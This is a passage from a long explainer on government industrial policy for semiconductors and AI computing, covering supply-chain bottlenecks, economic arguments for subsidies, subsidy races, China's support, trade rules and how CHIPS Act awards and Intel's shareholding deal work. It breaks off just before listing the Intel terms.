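# Industrial policy for semiconductors and AI: how governments support domestic production while restricting exports

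## How chips and AI computing are made, and what governments want from them

Semiconductors, or chips, are small pieces of silicon that carry electronic circuits. Phones, cars, weapons and washing machines depend on them, as do the data centres where companies train and run AI models. Governments support chip and AI companies at home with money, tariffs and purchases, and many also restrict foreign sales of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and computing power, above all to China. The support is a kind of industrial policy, meaning government action that favours chosen sectors, firms or technologies in order to change which industries a country has. The United States and China do the most of it, and Europe, Japan, South Korea and India also run large programmes.

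How much governments can achieve by supporting domestic production or restricting exports depends on how the industry is structured. It spans a dozen countries, but several stages rely on only one, two or three companies. Following a single product through production shows which stages these are.

### One AI chip, from software to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the H200, an AI chip (a processor for training and running AI models). Its engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the chip's billions of transistors, the switches that process data, and to simulate the design before production. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and the German-owned Siemens EDA together hold about 85% of the market for this software, according to Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*.

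Nvidia owns no factory, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, or company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Inside a TSMC factory, or fab, machines print the circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. This step, called photolithography, resembles developing a photograph, and the machines repeat it layer by layer until the wafer carries many copies of the chip. Testing equipment then finds the defective copies, and saws cut out the good ones, called dies. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a node. Engineers name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. However, the number stopped matching a physical length on the chip at around the 28-nanometre generation (Miao, 2024, *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*).

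An AI chip has three critical components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026): the logic die that does the calculating, the memory that supplies it with data, and the packaging that joins the two. The memory is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data very fast. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's H200 chip carries 141 gigabytes of it. TSMC sets the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate packaging. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory for these chips. It is labour-intensive work that chip companies began sending to cheaper countries in the 1960s, and Chinese firms do it well. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about sixteen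 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

Finished processors go into server racks, and thousands of racks fill a data centre. Together they provide compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that a single AI rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips of all kinds, and that chips account for more than half of all capital spending on AI data centres. LaRocca works for the American chip companies' trade association, which has an interest in large figures, but the proportion explains why governments that care about AI soon come to care about fabs.

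The narrowest bottleneck in the supply chain is upstream of TSMC, in chipmaking equipment. According to Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, five companies dominate the supply of the machines used in fabs: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML or the Dutch government can therefore decide which companies get to make those chips by the usual method.

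TSMC does about 90% of fabrication at advanced nodes, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. Its share of foundry work across all generations is somewhat smaller. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were the two companies' own products. Winning orders from other firms is harder, and Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell in the second quarter.

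The scarcest component changes from year to year. Epoch AI found that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its ASML machines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of component spending by the four biggest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon), up from half at the start of 2024. Logic was less of a constraint, since these designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025 and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. Government funding for a new logic fab in those years would therefore have done little to increase the supply of AI chips in the short run.

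### Why a fab costs so much and needs so many customers

Bown and Wang estimate that building and equipping a leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion. Goldberg and colleagues give about $2 billion without specifying the fab's generation, which is far too low for a leading-edge one. A recent commitment supports the higher figure. In July 2026, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona and said it would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging plants. That works out to an average of at most $25 billion per plant.

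Most of the money goes to machines. Each layer of a chip needs its own round of printing, etching and depositing material, and more advanced designs have more layers, so a wafer passes through the equipment many times. To produce wafers in volume, a fab needs many copies of each machine, in rooms clean enough to keep dust from ruining the circuits. TSMC has budgeted between $60 billion and $64 billion for capital spending in 2026 alone. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the main American law in this field, set aside a total of $39 billion across all companies, over five years, for building and equipping fabs.

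The spending also comes long before the income. According to Wei, it takes five to seven years to develop a new node, build the capacity and reach volume production. Miao shows from industry data that once the chips are on sale, their price drops quickly while the cost of adding capacity stays about the same. The owner has to fill the fab early and keep it full, because idle machines cost nearly as much as running ones.

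Hardly any company sells enough chips of its own to do that at the newest nodes. A foundry avoids this problem by pooling orders from many customers. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Those products went into phones, servers, cars and household electronics, so when one market slumped, the fabs still had work from the others. TSMC has also promised since its founding in 1987 never to sell chips under its own name, so customers can share their designs without helping a competitor.

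Foundries made possible the fabless company, which designs chips but owns no fab. Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom work this way, putting their money into research instead of factories. Fabless companies now make up roughly 90% of all chip firms and earn a third of the industry's revenue, according to Goldberg and colleagues. Intel and Samsung are integrated device manufacturers, meaning they still both design and make chips.

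These economics favour firms that are already ahead. Unit costs fall as a manufacturer gains experience (economists call this learning-by-doing), and early success at one node pays for research on the next. Miao finds that foundries almost always advance one node at a time, and that companies which stop competing at the most advanced nodes seldom return. No new firms have been entering at the frontier. This is discouraging for governments, because a subsidy can pay for a newcomer's building and machines, but the newcomer still has to persuade customers to leave a supplier that works.

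It also explains why American companies design and sell chips that are largely made by Taiwanese and Korean companies. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020 as production moved to East Asia, according to figures that Bown and Wang reproduce. Yet by LaRocca's count, companies headquartered in the United States made 53.4% of the world's chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984.

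### What counts as industrial policy

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines industrial policy as policies that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. Officials choose to promote some activities and, usually without saying so, not others. A tax credit for chip factories is therefore industrial policy, but a tax cut for every company is not. A national road network does not count either because it serves everybody, but a port does if officials deliberately put it beside a steelworks to favour steel.

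The measures that governments use in chips and AI divide into those that enable and those that restrict. Enabling measures give a domestic industry something it lacks:

- money, through grants, loans, tax credits or the purchase of shares
- protection from imports, through tariffs
- demand, through government purchasing
- access to shared facilities, such as research laboratories, public computing and sites with power for data centres

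Restrictive measures limit what companies may sell to certain foreign buyers, what technology and know-how they may transfer, and where abroad they may invest. Financial support is by far the most common instrument. Goldberg and colleagues identified 58 industrial policies for semiconductors in seventeen countries between 2010 and 2022, and various kinds of subsidy were the dominant form.

Some measures are hard to classify as enabling or restricting. A tariff restricts trade, but it belongs with the enabling measures because its purpose is to protect domestic producers. A guardrail, a subsidy condition that limits what the recipient may build or share in named countries, both enables and restricts. The US government stopped the Chinese investment firm Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip designer. That decision belongs with the restrictions because it kept technology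 from changing hands, even though no goods were crossing a border.

Whether an export restriction is industrial policy depends on its purpose. A rule that aims only to keep chips out of missiles is military policy, even if it affects the chip trade. If officials also hope to slow another country's chip industry, they are trying to change the structure of an economy, even though that economy is not their own. Researchers have tended to count such rules as industrial policy. Goldberg and colleagues, for example, list American export licensing alongside subsidy programmes among the major semiconductor policies of the period.

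### What governments say they want

Governments most often state economic growth as their aim. Of the 58 policies in that count, 38 mentioned growth or development and 23 mentioned international competitiveness. Officials hope that a chip industry will bring skilled jobs, as well as know-how that spreads to other businesses, as happened in Silicon Valley.

Resilience, the ability to withstand a cut in supply, appeared in ten of the policies. India and China were citing it in the early 2010s. The 2021 chip shortage then made it a concern nearly everywhere, after car plants in the United States and Germany shut down for lack of fairly simple chips. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) describes the American effort of the past decade as a push for more leading-edge production at home, so that less depends on one region. An earthquake, a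 blockade or a war around Taiwan would interrupt most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

National security appeared in only six policies, and not before 2018. This count probably understates its role, because the database collects commercial measures that treat foreign and domestic firms differently, and it ends in 2022, just as security was becoming the main public argument for restrictions. For military purposes, governments want a trustworthy supply of chips for their own weapons and want to keep advanced chips out of adversaries' weapons.

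The fourth aim, a lead in AI, is too recent to appear in those figures. The reasoning is that the country with the most compute will train the strongest models and gain both commercially and militarily from them. In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, titled *Winning the Race*. The conditions on selling the H200 to China reflect the same aim. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an exporter must show that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. That condition is hard to meet while memory is sold out, because every memory stack used in a chip for a Chinese buyer is unavailable to an American one.

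These aims can conflict, as they did in the 2021 chip shortage, when a security measure made supply less resilient. The pandemic caused most of the shortage, but the first Trump administration had also restricted chip sales to Chinese companies on security grounds. Chinese buyers responded by hoarding chips, which left fewer for everyone else, including American carmakers. Bown and Wang call part of the US shortage self-inflicted for this reason, and also blame American tariffs of 25%. Producing chips at home did not guarantee resilience either, since a winter storm in February 2021 cut power to the cluster of fabs around Austin, Texas, and made the shortage worse.

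The present round of policy began in China in 2014, when the government set up the Big Fund, a national investment fund for the chip industry that has since raised two further rounds. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a US government licence to export to it. In 2022 the United States greatly expanded both its support and its restrictions within three months. Congress passed the CHIPS Act that summer, and in October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Since 2025 the second Trump administration has used measures that earlier governments had rarely or never used in this industry. It took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved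 customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips on national security grounds.

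## The economic and security arguments for public support

The case for public support of a chip industry depends on showing that private companies, left alone, would produce or research less than the country needs. Otherwise, companies can build profitable fabs with their own money, and subsidies for unprofitable ones may pay for chips that cost more to make than they are worth. There are four main reasons to expect a shortfall in semiconductors: chipmakers learn by producing, their research also helps companies that did not pay for it, a few large firms gain by holding back capacity, and a war or blockade could cut off imports.

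### Learning by doing

Chipmakers' costs fall with experience, as engineers find and remove the causes of defects, so a newcomer starts with high costs and gets few orders. A temporary subsidy would let it produce at a loss until it has enough experience to compete. Economists call this the infant-industry argument, and they describe the fall in cost with a learning curve:

cost = c0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

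Q is total output so far, c0 is the unit cost when total output was Q0, and b determines how steep the curve is. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). Goldberg and colleagues estimate that b is about 0.36 for contract chipmaking, so each doubling cuts the unit cost by about 22%. After three doublings, a wafer costs about 47% of what it did at the start.

However, a company that doubles its own output should expect its cost to fall by less than the full 22%, because Q in this estimate is an index of experience that also counts other production. It adds up the foundry's output at the node in question, 18% of its output at other nodes, and 14% of what foundries in other countries have made at the same node. Suppose a foundry with only one node has made 100,000 wafers and foreign foundries have made a million at that node. The index is then about 238,000. If the foundry makes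 another 100,000 wafers while the others make no more, the index rises by 42% and the foundry's cost falls by about 12%.

Foundries keep their costs secret, so Goldberg and colleagues inferred them from the prices that fabless companies reported paying for wafers between 2004 and 2019. They estimated a learning rate of 4.5% when they counted only a foundry's own output at a node, 12.4% when they included its other nodes, and 22.3% when they also included foreign output. The increase comes from the way latecomers set prices. At the 90-nanometre node, Chinese wafers entered the market at much lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese ones, then became cheaper only slowly. In the full model, the researchers interpret the low opening price as a sign that Chinese foundries had learned from the pioneers. Early subsidies could produce the same pattern, and the researchers cannot rule this out for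 China, although they see low opening prices in the other follower countries too.

The estimate is also not very stable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 28%, but slides from the same project four months earlier, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), gave a rate of 44%. The lower figure is easier to believe because older research on memory chips found 20% to 30%.

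Even a steep learning curve does not by itself justify a subsidy. A company that expects its costs to fall as it gains experience will accept early losses or low margins if the later savings are worth more. If all those savings go to the company, it already has the right incentive to produce, and public money would pay for early output that costs more than it is worth. Chipmakers do seem to plan this way. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, ran integrated circuits at Texas Instruments in the 1960s and cut prices every quarter, even when the market did not require it, to gain orders and experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that foundries in Taiwan would typically have charged 9% more if they had ignored the effect of current output on future costs.

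Supporters of subsidies reply that a newcomer may not find investors willing to wait years for a fab to earn money, and governments often describe their own investments as patient capital for this reason. This argument is about finance, so it needs evidence that lenders turned down projects that would have paid off. Learning still makes a subsidy more powerful when there is another justification for it, because the subsidy lowers prices, lower prices bring orders, and the extra output lowers costs again.

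### Know-how that reaches other companies

A similar argument supports subsidizing research, except that here some of the benefit goes to rivals. A foundry that solves a manufacturing problem pays for the work, but a rival can hire its engineers, buy a machine that the supplier has improved as a result, or take over a customer whose design is already finished. The foundry weighs the cost of research only against its own share of the benefit, so it does less research than would be best for everyone. A subsidy can make up the difference.

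The evidence for such spillovers is fairly good, though their size is uncertain. Miao estimated, from how often lagging foundries moved up a node between 2010 and 2023, that a follower pays 22% of what the leader pays for a unit of research effort at the same node. The confidence interval runs from 7% to 92%, so the saving could be very large or very small. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers as the foundry does, so foreign experience may matter more in total.

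Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In the 1950s Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license technology from abroad, and in 40% of cases it forced changes in their favour. Taiwan's government developed technology with the American company RCA at a public pilot plant, then passed it on to private firms, including TSMC. Three South Korean conglomerates formed 22 technology alliances, mostly with American companies, between 1983 and 1985. China used many of the same policies for decades with less success. One explanation is that until the 2010s its home market for chips was too small to persuade foreign companies to trade technology for access.

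Spillovers also carry the benefits of a government's subsidy abroad. Its taxpayers pay for research that helps foundries and chip buyers everywhere, so each government would prefer that another one pay. The usual reply is that knowledge flows both ways, and that some of it stays near the fab in the skills of local engineers. Goldberg and colleagues call the evidence on skills anecdotal and note that Taiwan had invested heavily in education before it had fabs. Companies can also withhold knowledge. Japanese chipmakers expected to compete with Korean ones, so they shared much less with them than American firms did. On the whole, spillovers make a good case for governments to fund research jointly, but a weaker one for funding it alone.

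### Too few sellers

A company with few rivals earns more by limiting its capacity, because each extra wafer lowers the price of all its others. The company therefore stops expanding while buyers would still pay more for another wafer than it costs to make. A subsidy lowers the cost of capacity, so the company builds closer to the amount that buyers want.

The size of the shortfall depends on the number of sellers and on how strongly buyers react to price. Miao estimates that a 1% price cut raises sales of advanced wafers by about 1.5%. If N equally efficient foundries make a node and nothing threatens trade, the model then gives

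price = cost × 1.5N / (1.5N − 1)

With one foundry, the price is three times the cost of capacity. With two, it is 1.5 times the cost, and with five, it is only about 15% above cost. Very few companies still make chips at the newest nodes, so the potential gain from more capacity is large.

One objection is that such a subsidy goes to companies that already earn high profits. It may also widen the leader's advantage, because experience at one node lowers its costs at others. An older line of theory treats the profits as a reason for support, because a government can subsidise its national champion to win profits that would otherwise go to foreign rivals. Policymakers seldom make this argument openly for chips, and it does not fit an American subsidy to TSMC or Samsung, whose profits go mainly to shareholders outside the United States. It fits Intel better, if Intel can win foundry customers.

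A government can also deal with market power by helping more companies compete. In the industry's early decades, American antitrust policy and a military rule that contractors share their technology spread know-how quickly among firms. Subsidising a second or third supplier can also increase competition, but it loses some of the efficiency of concentrating experience in one company.

### Imports that might stop

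American companies such as Apple and Nvidia generate about half of all foundry revenue, but less than 10% of specialist foundries' capacity is in the United States, according to Miao's data. If a war or an embargo stopped trade with East Asia, the country could not replace those chips quickly unless the capacity already existed, because a new fab takes years to build. A company that keeps a fab in an expensive country provides a kind of insurance, but it cannot charge everyone who benefits. It also has little reason to consider the losses its own failure would cause further along the supply chain. Goldberg and colleagues cite theoretical work in which this last problem may justify permanent subsidies.

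One counterargument is that companies already have good reasons to protect themselves. TSMC and its customers would lose enormously from a disruption. In 2010 TSMC told investors that the location of its fabs was a minor consideration, since the industry took free trade for granted, and in 2020 less than 10% of its capacity was outside Taiwan. It then announced plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Some of that change would probably have happened without subsidies. TSMC attributed it to both customers' wish for geographical flexibility and the government support on offer, and the announcements alone don't show how much each mattered.

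A local fab also offers only partial protection against supply disruptions, because it still needs foreign machines, spare parts and materials, and its chips may have to go abroad for packaging. The security argument is therefore strongest when a government considers the whole supply chain and when a disruption is likely enough to be worth insuring against.

### How large a subsidy the risk would justify

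Miao built a model of foundry competition to answer that last question. Time runs in quarters, and each quarter has three steps:

1. At most one foundry, picked at random, decides how much to spend on research. If the research succeeds, the foundry moves up one node.
2. Every foundry decides how much capacity to install in the United States, mainland China and the rest of the world.
3. Trade either continues or stops. If it continues, chips made anywhere can go anywhere. If it stops, each region has only the chips made inside it.

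Foundries must choose where to build before they know whether trade will stop. With p as the probability of a disruption, a foundry adds capacity in a region until

(1 − p) × (extra revenue on the world market) + p × (extra revenue in that region) = cost of capacity × (1 − subsidy rate)

If there is no chance that American buyers will lose access to foreign plants, only the world market matters and foundries build where it is cheapest. As that chance rises, a plant in the United States becomes more valuable because it may be the only one able to serve those buyers.

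How much the American government should pay depends on the same trade-off. American buyers get all the benefit of extra capacity when trade stops, but they share it with buyers everywhere when trade continues, and they make up only about a quarter of demand in the model. Miao looks for the subsidy that maximises American consumer welfare, meaning the value buyers get from chips above what they pay, minus the cost of the subsidy. Miao's results below compare each case with no subsidy.

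| Chance that trade stops | Technology in the model | Best US subsidy, as share of capacity cost | Gain in US consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | fixed, two foundries | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | fixed, one foundry | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| 20% | foundries can innovate | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 35% | foundries can innovate | 25% | 6% |

The last row matches the 25% tax credit in the original CHIPS Act. About 15% of the gain comes from faster innovation, both in the 35% case in Miao's introduction and in the detailed calculation at 20% risk. The rest comes from more capacity at the current level of technology. In this model, then, a country subsidises fabs mainly for insurance and cheaper chips, with better technology as a smaller added benefit.

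These results depend heavily on the probability of disruption, which nobody knows. Miao's 20% comes from research on economic disasters combined with an index of geopolitical tension. The 35% is the risk that would make the 25% credit then in force optimal, and has no similar evidence behind it. Because the model draws the shock again every quarter, a 35% risk means that trade stops about a third of the time. That is a far larger risk than a one-in-three chance of a war over Taiwan within twenty years. Congress has since raised the credit to 35%, which would be optimal only if the risk were even higher.

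Several other assumptions affect the answer:

- **A complete stop.** A disruption ends all trade between the three regions. A partial one, in which the United States could still buy from South Korea, would make American capacity less valuable.
- **Small cost differences.** Miao assumes that capacity costs 7.5% less in East Asia than in the United States before any government incentives, and that foreign companies face no extra cost in America. TSMC's finance chief said in 2023 that construction in Arizona could cost up to five times as much as in Taiwan. Construction is a small share of the total, since machines cost about the same everywhere, but a wider gap would make each subsidy dollar buy less.
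- **Instant capacity.** Foundries choose their capacity afresh each quarter. Real fabs take years to build and last for many more, so a real subsidy works more slowly and a mistake costs more.
- **No rival subsidies.** Other governments do not respond.

Miao's estimate of the best subsidy leaves out several factors that would raise it. Miao estimates demand from shipments of phones, tablets and computers, which leaves out the recent boom in AI chips. The welfare measure also excludes jobs, benefits to other industries, and the military value of a secure supply. The 25% figure is therefore more useful for illustrating how the best subsidy rises with risk than as a recommended rate.

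### When several governments subsidise

A beggar-thy-neighbour subsidy makes the country that pays it better off by making other countries worse off. A subsidy can reduce foreign producers' sales without doing this, because foreign buyers may gain more from lower prices than the producers lose. In Miao's model, a 25% American subsidy at 20% risk raises consumer welfare in other regions by 4.6%. About 70% of that gain comes from faster innovation, which foundries can use in their fabs everywhere. Other regions lose when trade stops, because some capacity has moved to America, but on average the gain is larger. This could reverse if building in America cost much more than building elsewhere, because the subsidy would then mostly move production without making chips cheaper. The calculation leaves out the profits of foreign foundries.

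The larger worry is a subsidy race, in which governments raise their support in response to one another. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) uses records from the monitoring group Global Trade Alert to count industrial policy measures in China, the European Union and the United States that favour domestic over foreign firms. Across all industries, the count rose from an average of about 1,100 a year in 2009 to 2019 to nearly 1,900 a year in 2022 to 2024. Subsidies in one of these economies often came soon after subsidies in another, and import restrictions frequently followed. The sequence alone does not prove that one caused the other, because the pandemic and the chip shortage hit all three economies at about the same time.

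Governments are also subsidising the same industries. Martín Espejo's *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (2026) compares the share of subsidy measures that cover advanced or dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Between 2009–16 and 2025–26, it rose from 33% to 76% in the United States, from 50% to 70% in the European Union, and from 85% to 98% in China. These are shares of the number of measures, so a small grant counts as much as a large one.

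Whether a subsidy race does harm depends on what the subsidies achieve. Goldberg and colleagues describe how it could become a "race to the top". If experience lowers costs most at the beginning, several countries can each gain a lot from a modest amount of production, and the extra competition will keep prices down. They have not yet simulated such a race. Miao is more pessimistic and suggests that it could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government has a reason to subsidise but all end up worse off and only the companies gain. This is also a conjecture, since Miao's model includes only one subsidising government.

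*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) models two governments that respond to each other. Each subsidises research at its own firm, and one also taxes sales by the other country's firm. More support in one country gives the other a reason to increase its own. Both countries benefit only if each product becomes much more valuable as more people use it, and if the two products are weak substitutes or work well together. If buyers can easily replace one product with the other, the firms mostly take business from each other.

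Foundry services at the same node seem closer to that second case. Goldberg and colleagues' estimates imply that a supplier that raises its price by 1% relative to rivals at the same node loses roughly 16% of its orders. Two governments that pay for the same kind of fab are therefore more likely to waste money than two that support different stages of production, such as packaging and chipmaking equipment. But Hashimzade and Sun leave out learning and the risk of a trade disruption, either of which could make a second supplier worth having.

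There is some direct evidence of how American subsidies affect Chinese companies. Hu, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *The cross-border spillover effect of U.S. government subsidies on firms’ innovation*, matched American subsidy records to the patents of listed Chinese firms and to data on who supplied, bought from or competed with whom. They then compared Chinese firms linked to a subsidised American company with similar firms whose American partners or rivals had received nothing. The results differ sharply by position in the supply chain:

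- Chinese suppliers to subsidised companies produced roughly 28% fewer patents. The American companies had dropped Chinese suppliers and signed up domestic ones.
- Chinese customers produced roughly 93% more. The subsidies lowered American companies' costs, and these customers' own unit costs fell as well.
- Chinese competitors produced roughly 83% more. The Chinese government had increased its own subsidies to them, and they spent more on research.

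The last result comes closest here to direct evidence of a subsidy race. It also suggests that a subsidy meant to strengthen American firms can speed up innovation at their Chinese rivals. But the effects are too large to take at face value. The estimate for all linked firms falls by about half when Hu and colleagues account for research spending and Chinese subsidies, which they can do only for a smaller sample. Fast-growing American companies may also attract both subsidies and dynamic Chinese partners. The direction of the overall result holds when they use only state and local subsidies, or only years before 2018, which makes it less likely that Washington was simply reacting to China's progress. The study covers all industries and stops in 2021, before the CHIPS Act and the main export controls. Chinese firms that can no longer buy advanced American products will not gain as customers.

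### How China's support compares

American and European officials often justify their own programmes by pointing to China's. China spends far more in total than any other country, but Goldberg and colleagues conclude that its support is not exceptional for the size of its market. They found that support announced from 2010 to 2022 totalled $42 per $1,000 of average annual GDP in China and $51 in South Korea.

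The evidence for both figures is weak. The ratio implies a total of about $500 billion for China. The Big Fund accounts for $47 billion of that, and nearly all the rest is an estimate of provincial spending by JW Insights, a Chinese market research firm, which the researchers took from the *Financial Times*. They do not know how the firm made the estimate or whether it includes the Big Fund. If it does, they counted that money twice. Better numbers are hard to find because China's central government usually sets goals and leaves provinces to design and pay for their own programmes. For Korea, $72 billion of the roughly $78 billion comes from a single announcement in 2021, the Korean New Deal, and governments do not always spend what they announce.

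The second method uses no spending data and instead treats as subsidy any difference in foundries' costs that wages, quality and technology cannot explain. On this measure, costs between 2004 and 2019 were 6.3% lower in China than in Taiwan, compared with 6.8% lower in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea and 4.3% in the United States, so China again looks ordinary. But the method also counts as subsidy anything the model fails to measure, such as cheap electricity. The ranking is also unstable. Europe's advantage went from second-largest in the October 2025 slides to second-smallest in the paper four months later.

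In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined government support for 21 large chip companies, using their accounts for 2014 to 2018. It counted government shareholdings that earn less than a private investor would accept, a form of help that budgets do not show. Goldberg and colleagues report that, by this measure, several Chinese firms received large amounts of support, mostly through such shareholdings. Samsung and Intel also received large sums, mainly through grants and tax breaks.

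Goldberg and colleagues object that the OECD judged each company's returns year by year. A new fab loses money at first, and a fund that backs many companies expects a few successes to pay for the failures, so the method can count patient investment as a subsidy. Their own count can overstate support because it includes the full value of a loan or share purchase even if the government later gets its money back. The OECD method also leaves out unlisted and failed companies, so it could miss a good deal of Chinese support.

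Goldberg and colleagues found no new industrial policies in Taiwan, while the OECD identified it as a major supporter. The difference may arise because Goldberg and colleagues count new announcements and so miss long-standing tax breaks.

The evidence indicates that every major producer subsidises chips and that China spends the most, but nobody can say reliably whether its spending is unusually high for the size of its economy. The data end in 2022, before China's third Big Fund round of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in 2024. Size-adjusted figures help show whether China behaves differently from other governments, but they don't measure the effect on competing foundries, which depends on the total amount of subsidised capacity, regardless of the share of GDP China spent on it.

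### What trade rules cover

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict subsidies much less than they restrict tariffs. They prohibit subsidies that depend on either exporting or using domestic goods instead of imports. Most others are "actionable", meaning another country can challenge them if it proves that they caused injury. Governments must also report their subsidies to the WTO, but as Goldberg points out in the 2025 slides, nobody can enforce that duty.

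A tax credit for any company that builds a fab in the country is generally allowed unless someone proves harm, but a credit that required the company to buy domestic machines would be prohibited. Harm is difficult to prove while a fab is under construction, and by the time its chips reach the market, the government has already spent the money. Martín Espejo notes that the reporting system also captures only part of the support that governments provide through banks, investment funds and tax breaks. The same kinds of support make China's total hard to establish.

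Trade rules on subsidies are loose partly because trade economists used to worry less about foreign subsidies than about tariffs. They reasoned that if a government made its exports cheaper at its own taxpayers' expense, buyers elsewhere would benefit. They gave little weight to the companies and workers who lose business, or to the danger of depending on a supplier that might stop selling. Security is now the argument governments use most for supporting chip production, and it is one of the hardest to challenge under trade law because they can invoke the WTO's security exceptions.

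## Grants, loans and government shareholdings

Governments pay for chip plants mainly by giving companies money, lending it to them or buying shares in them. These methods differ in who bears the loss if a project fails and who keeps the gain if it succeeds. Suppose a government puts $1 billion behind a new fab:

| Method | If the fab fails | If the fab succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The government loses $1 billion | The company's owners keep all the profit |
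| Loan | The government loses whatever it cannot recover from the company | The government gets its money back with interest, and the owners keep the rest |
| Loan guarantee | The government pays the lender what the company cannot | The government gets a fee at most |
| Shares | The government loses money alongside the other owners | The government's shares rise in value with everyone else's |

A government can also ask for a warrant, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrant lets the government share in the company's gains without increasing its own possible loss, because it can leave the warrant unused if the company does badly.

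A grant is entirely a subsidy, but a loan or share purchase is a subsidy only to the extent that its terms are better than a private lender or investor would offer. If banks would charge a chipmaker 6% interest and the government charges 2%, a $1 billion loan saves the company $40 million a year. A government that buys shares at the market price gives no subsidy, though its money may still help a company that cannot find other buyers.

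### How a CHIPS Act award works

Most of the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories goes to grants, which the Commerce Department calls direct funding. Congress reserved $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies. By mid-July 2026, Commerce had awarded $31.7 billion of the remaining $35.5 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Commerce could also have supported up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees, but it had lent only $6.8 billion, to three companies.

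Companies apply in response to a published notice of what Commerce will fund. A company's headquarters can be abroad, but the plant must be in the United States. Officials give most weight to the project's effect on economic and national security. They also look at likely customers, the company's finances, its construction plans and its plans for workers. For materials and equipment projects, they consider how much public money is needed to make the project viable in the United States. This is a test of additionality, the share of supported investment that would not have happened without the support.

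Commerce and the company then negotiate the amount. Commerce forecasts the project's profits and counts other help, including the federal tax credit for building fabs. The company has a reason to forecast low profits, because they make a larger grant look necessary. To counter this, Commerce used upside sharing, under which a company that earns more than an agreed threshold pays the government part of the excess. By July 2025 it had negotiated such terms for 27 of 40 projects. GAO found that officials wanted the terms to discourage companies from understating their profits, not to collect a share of them.

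Commerce pays as the company reaches milestones, such as finishing a building, installing machines or producing a minimum number of chips. Each milestone has an anticipated date, which the company can miss without penalty, and usually a later due date, after which it loses that payment. The whole project has a clawback date, after which Commerce may demand back money already paid. Companies can renegotiate these dates. To add a third plant that would open sooner, one company moved the dates for two projects, which it now expects to finish two years late.

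Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones by April 2026, all by their due dates and about half by their anticipated dates. By then, the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. But Intel, which no longer had any milestones to meet, received $7.865 billion, or 60% of the payments. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of their awards.

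### How Intel's grant became a shareholding

Intel signed an ordinary award in November 2024, worth up to $7.865 billion for six projects. It had received about $2.2 billion when President Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign in August 2025 over his ties to China. Trump had long opposed the subsidies and told Congress that the CHIPS Act was a "horrible, horrible thing", as Calidas and Li, in *Beyond Rhetoric*, recount. On 22 August Intel and Commerce agreed to exchange the unpaid money for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's notice to the stock market regulator, sets out the terms:

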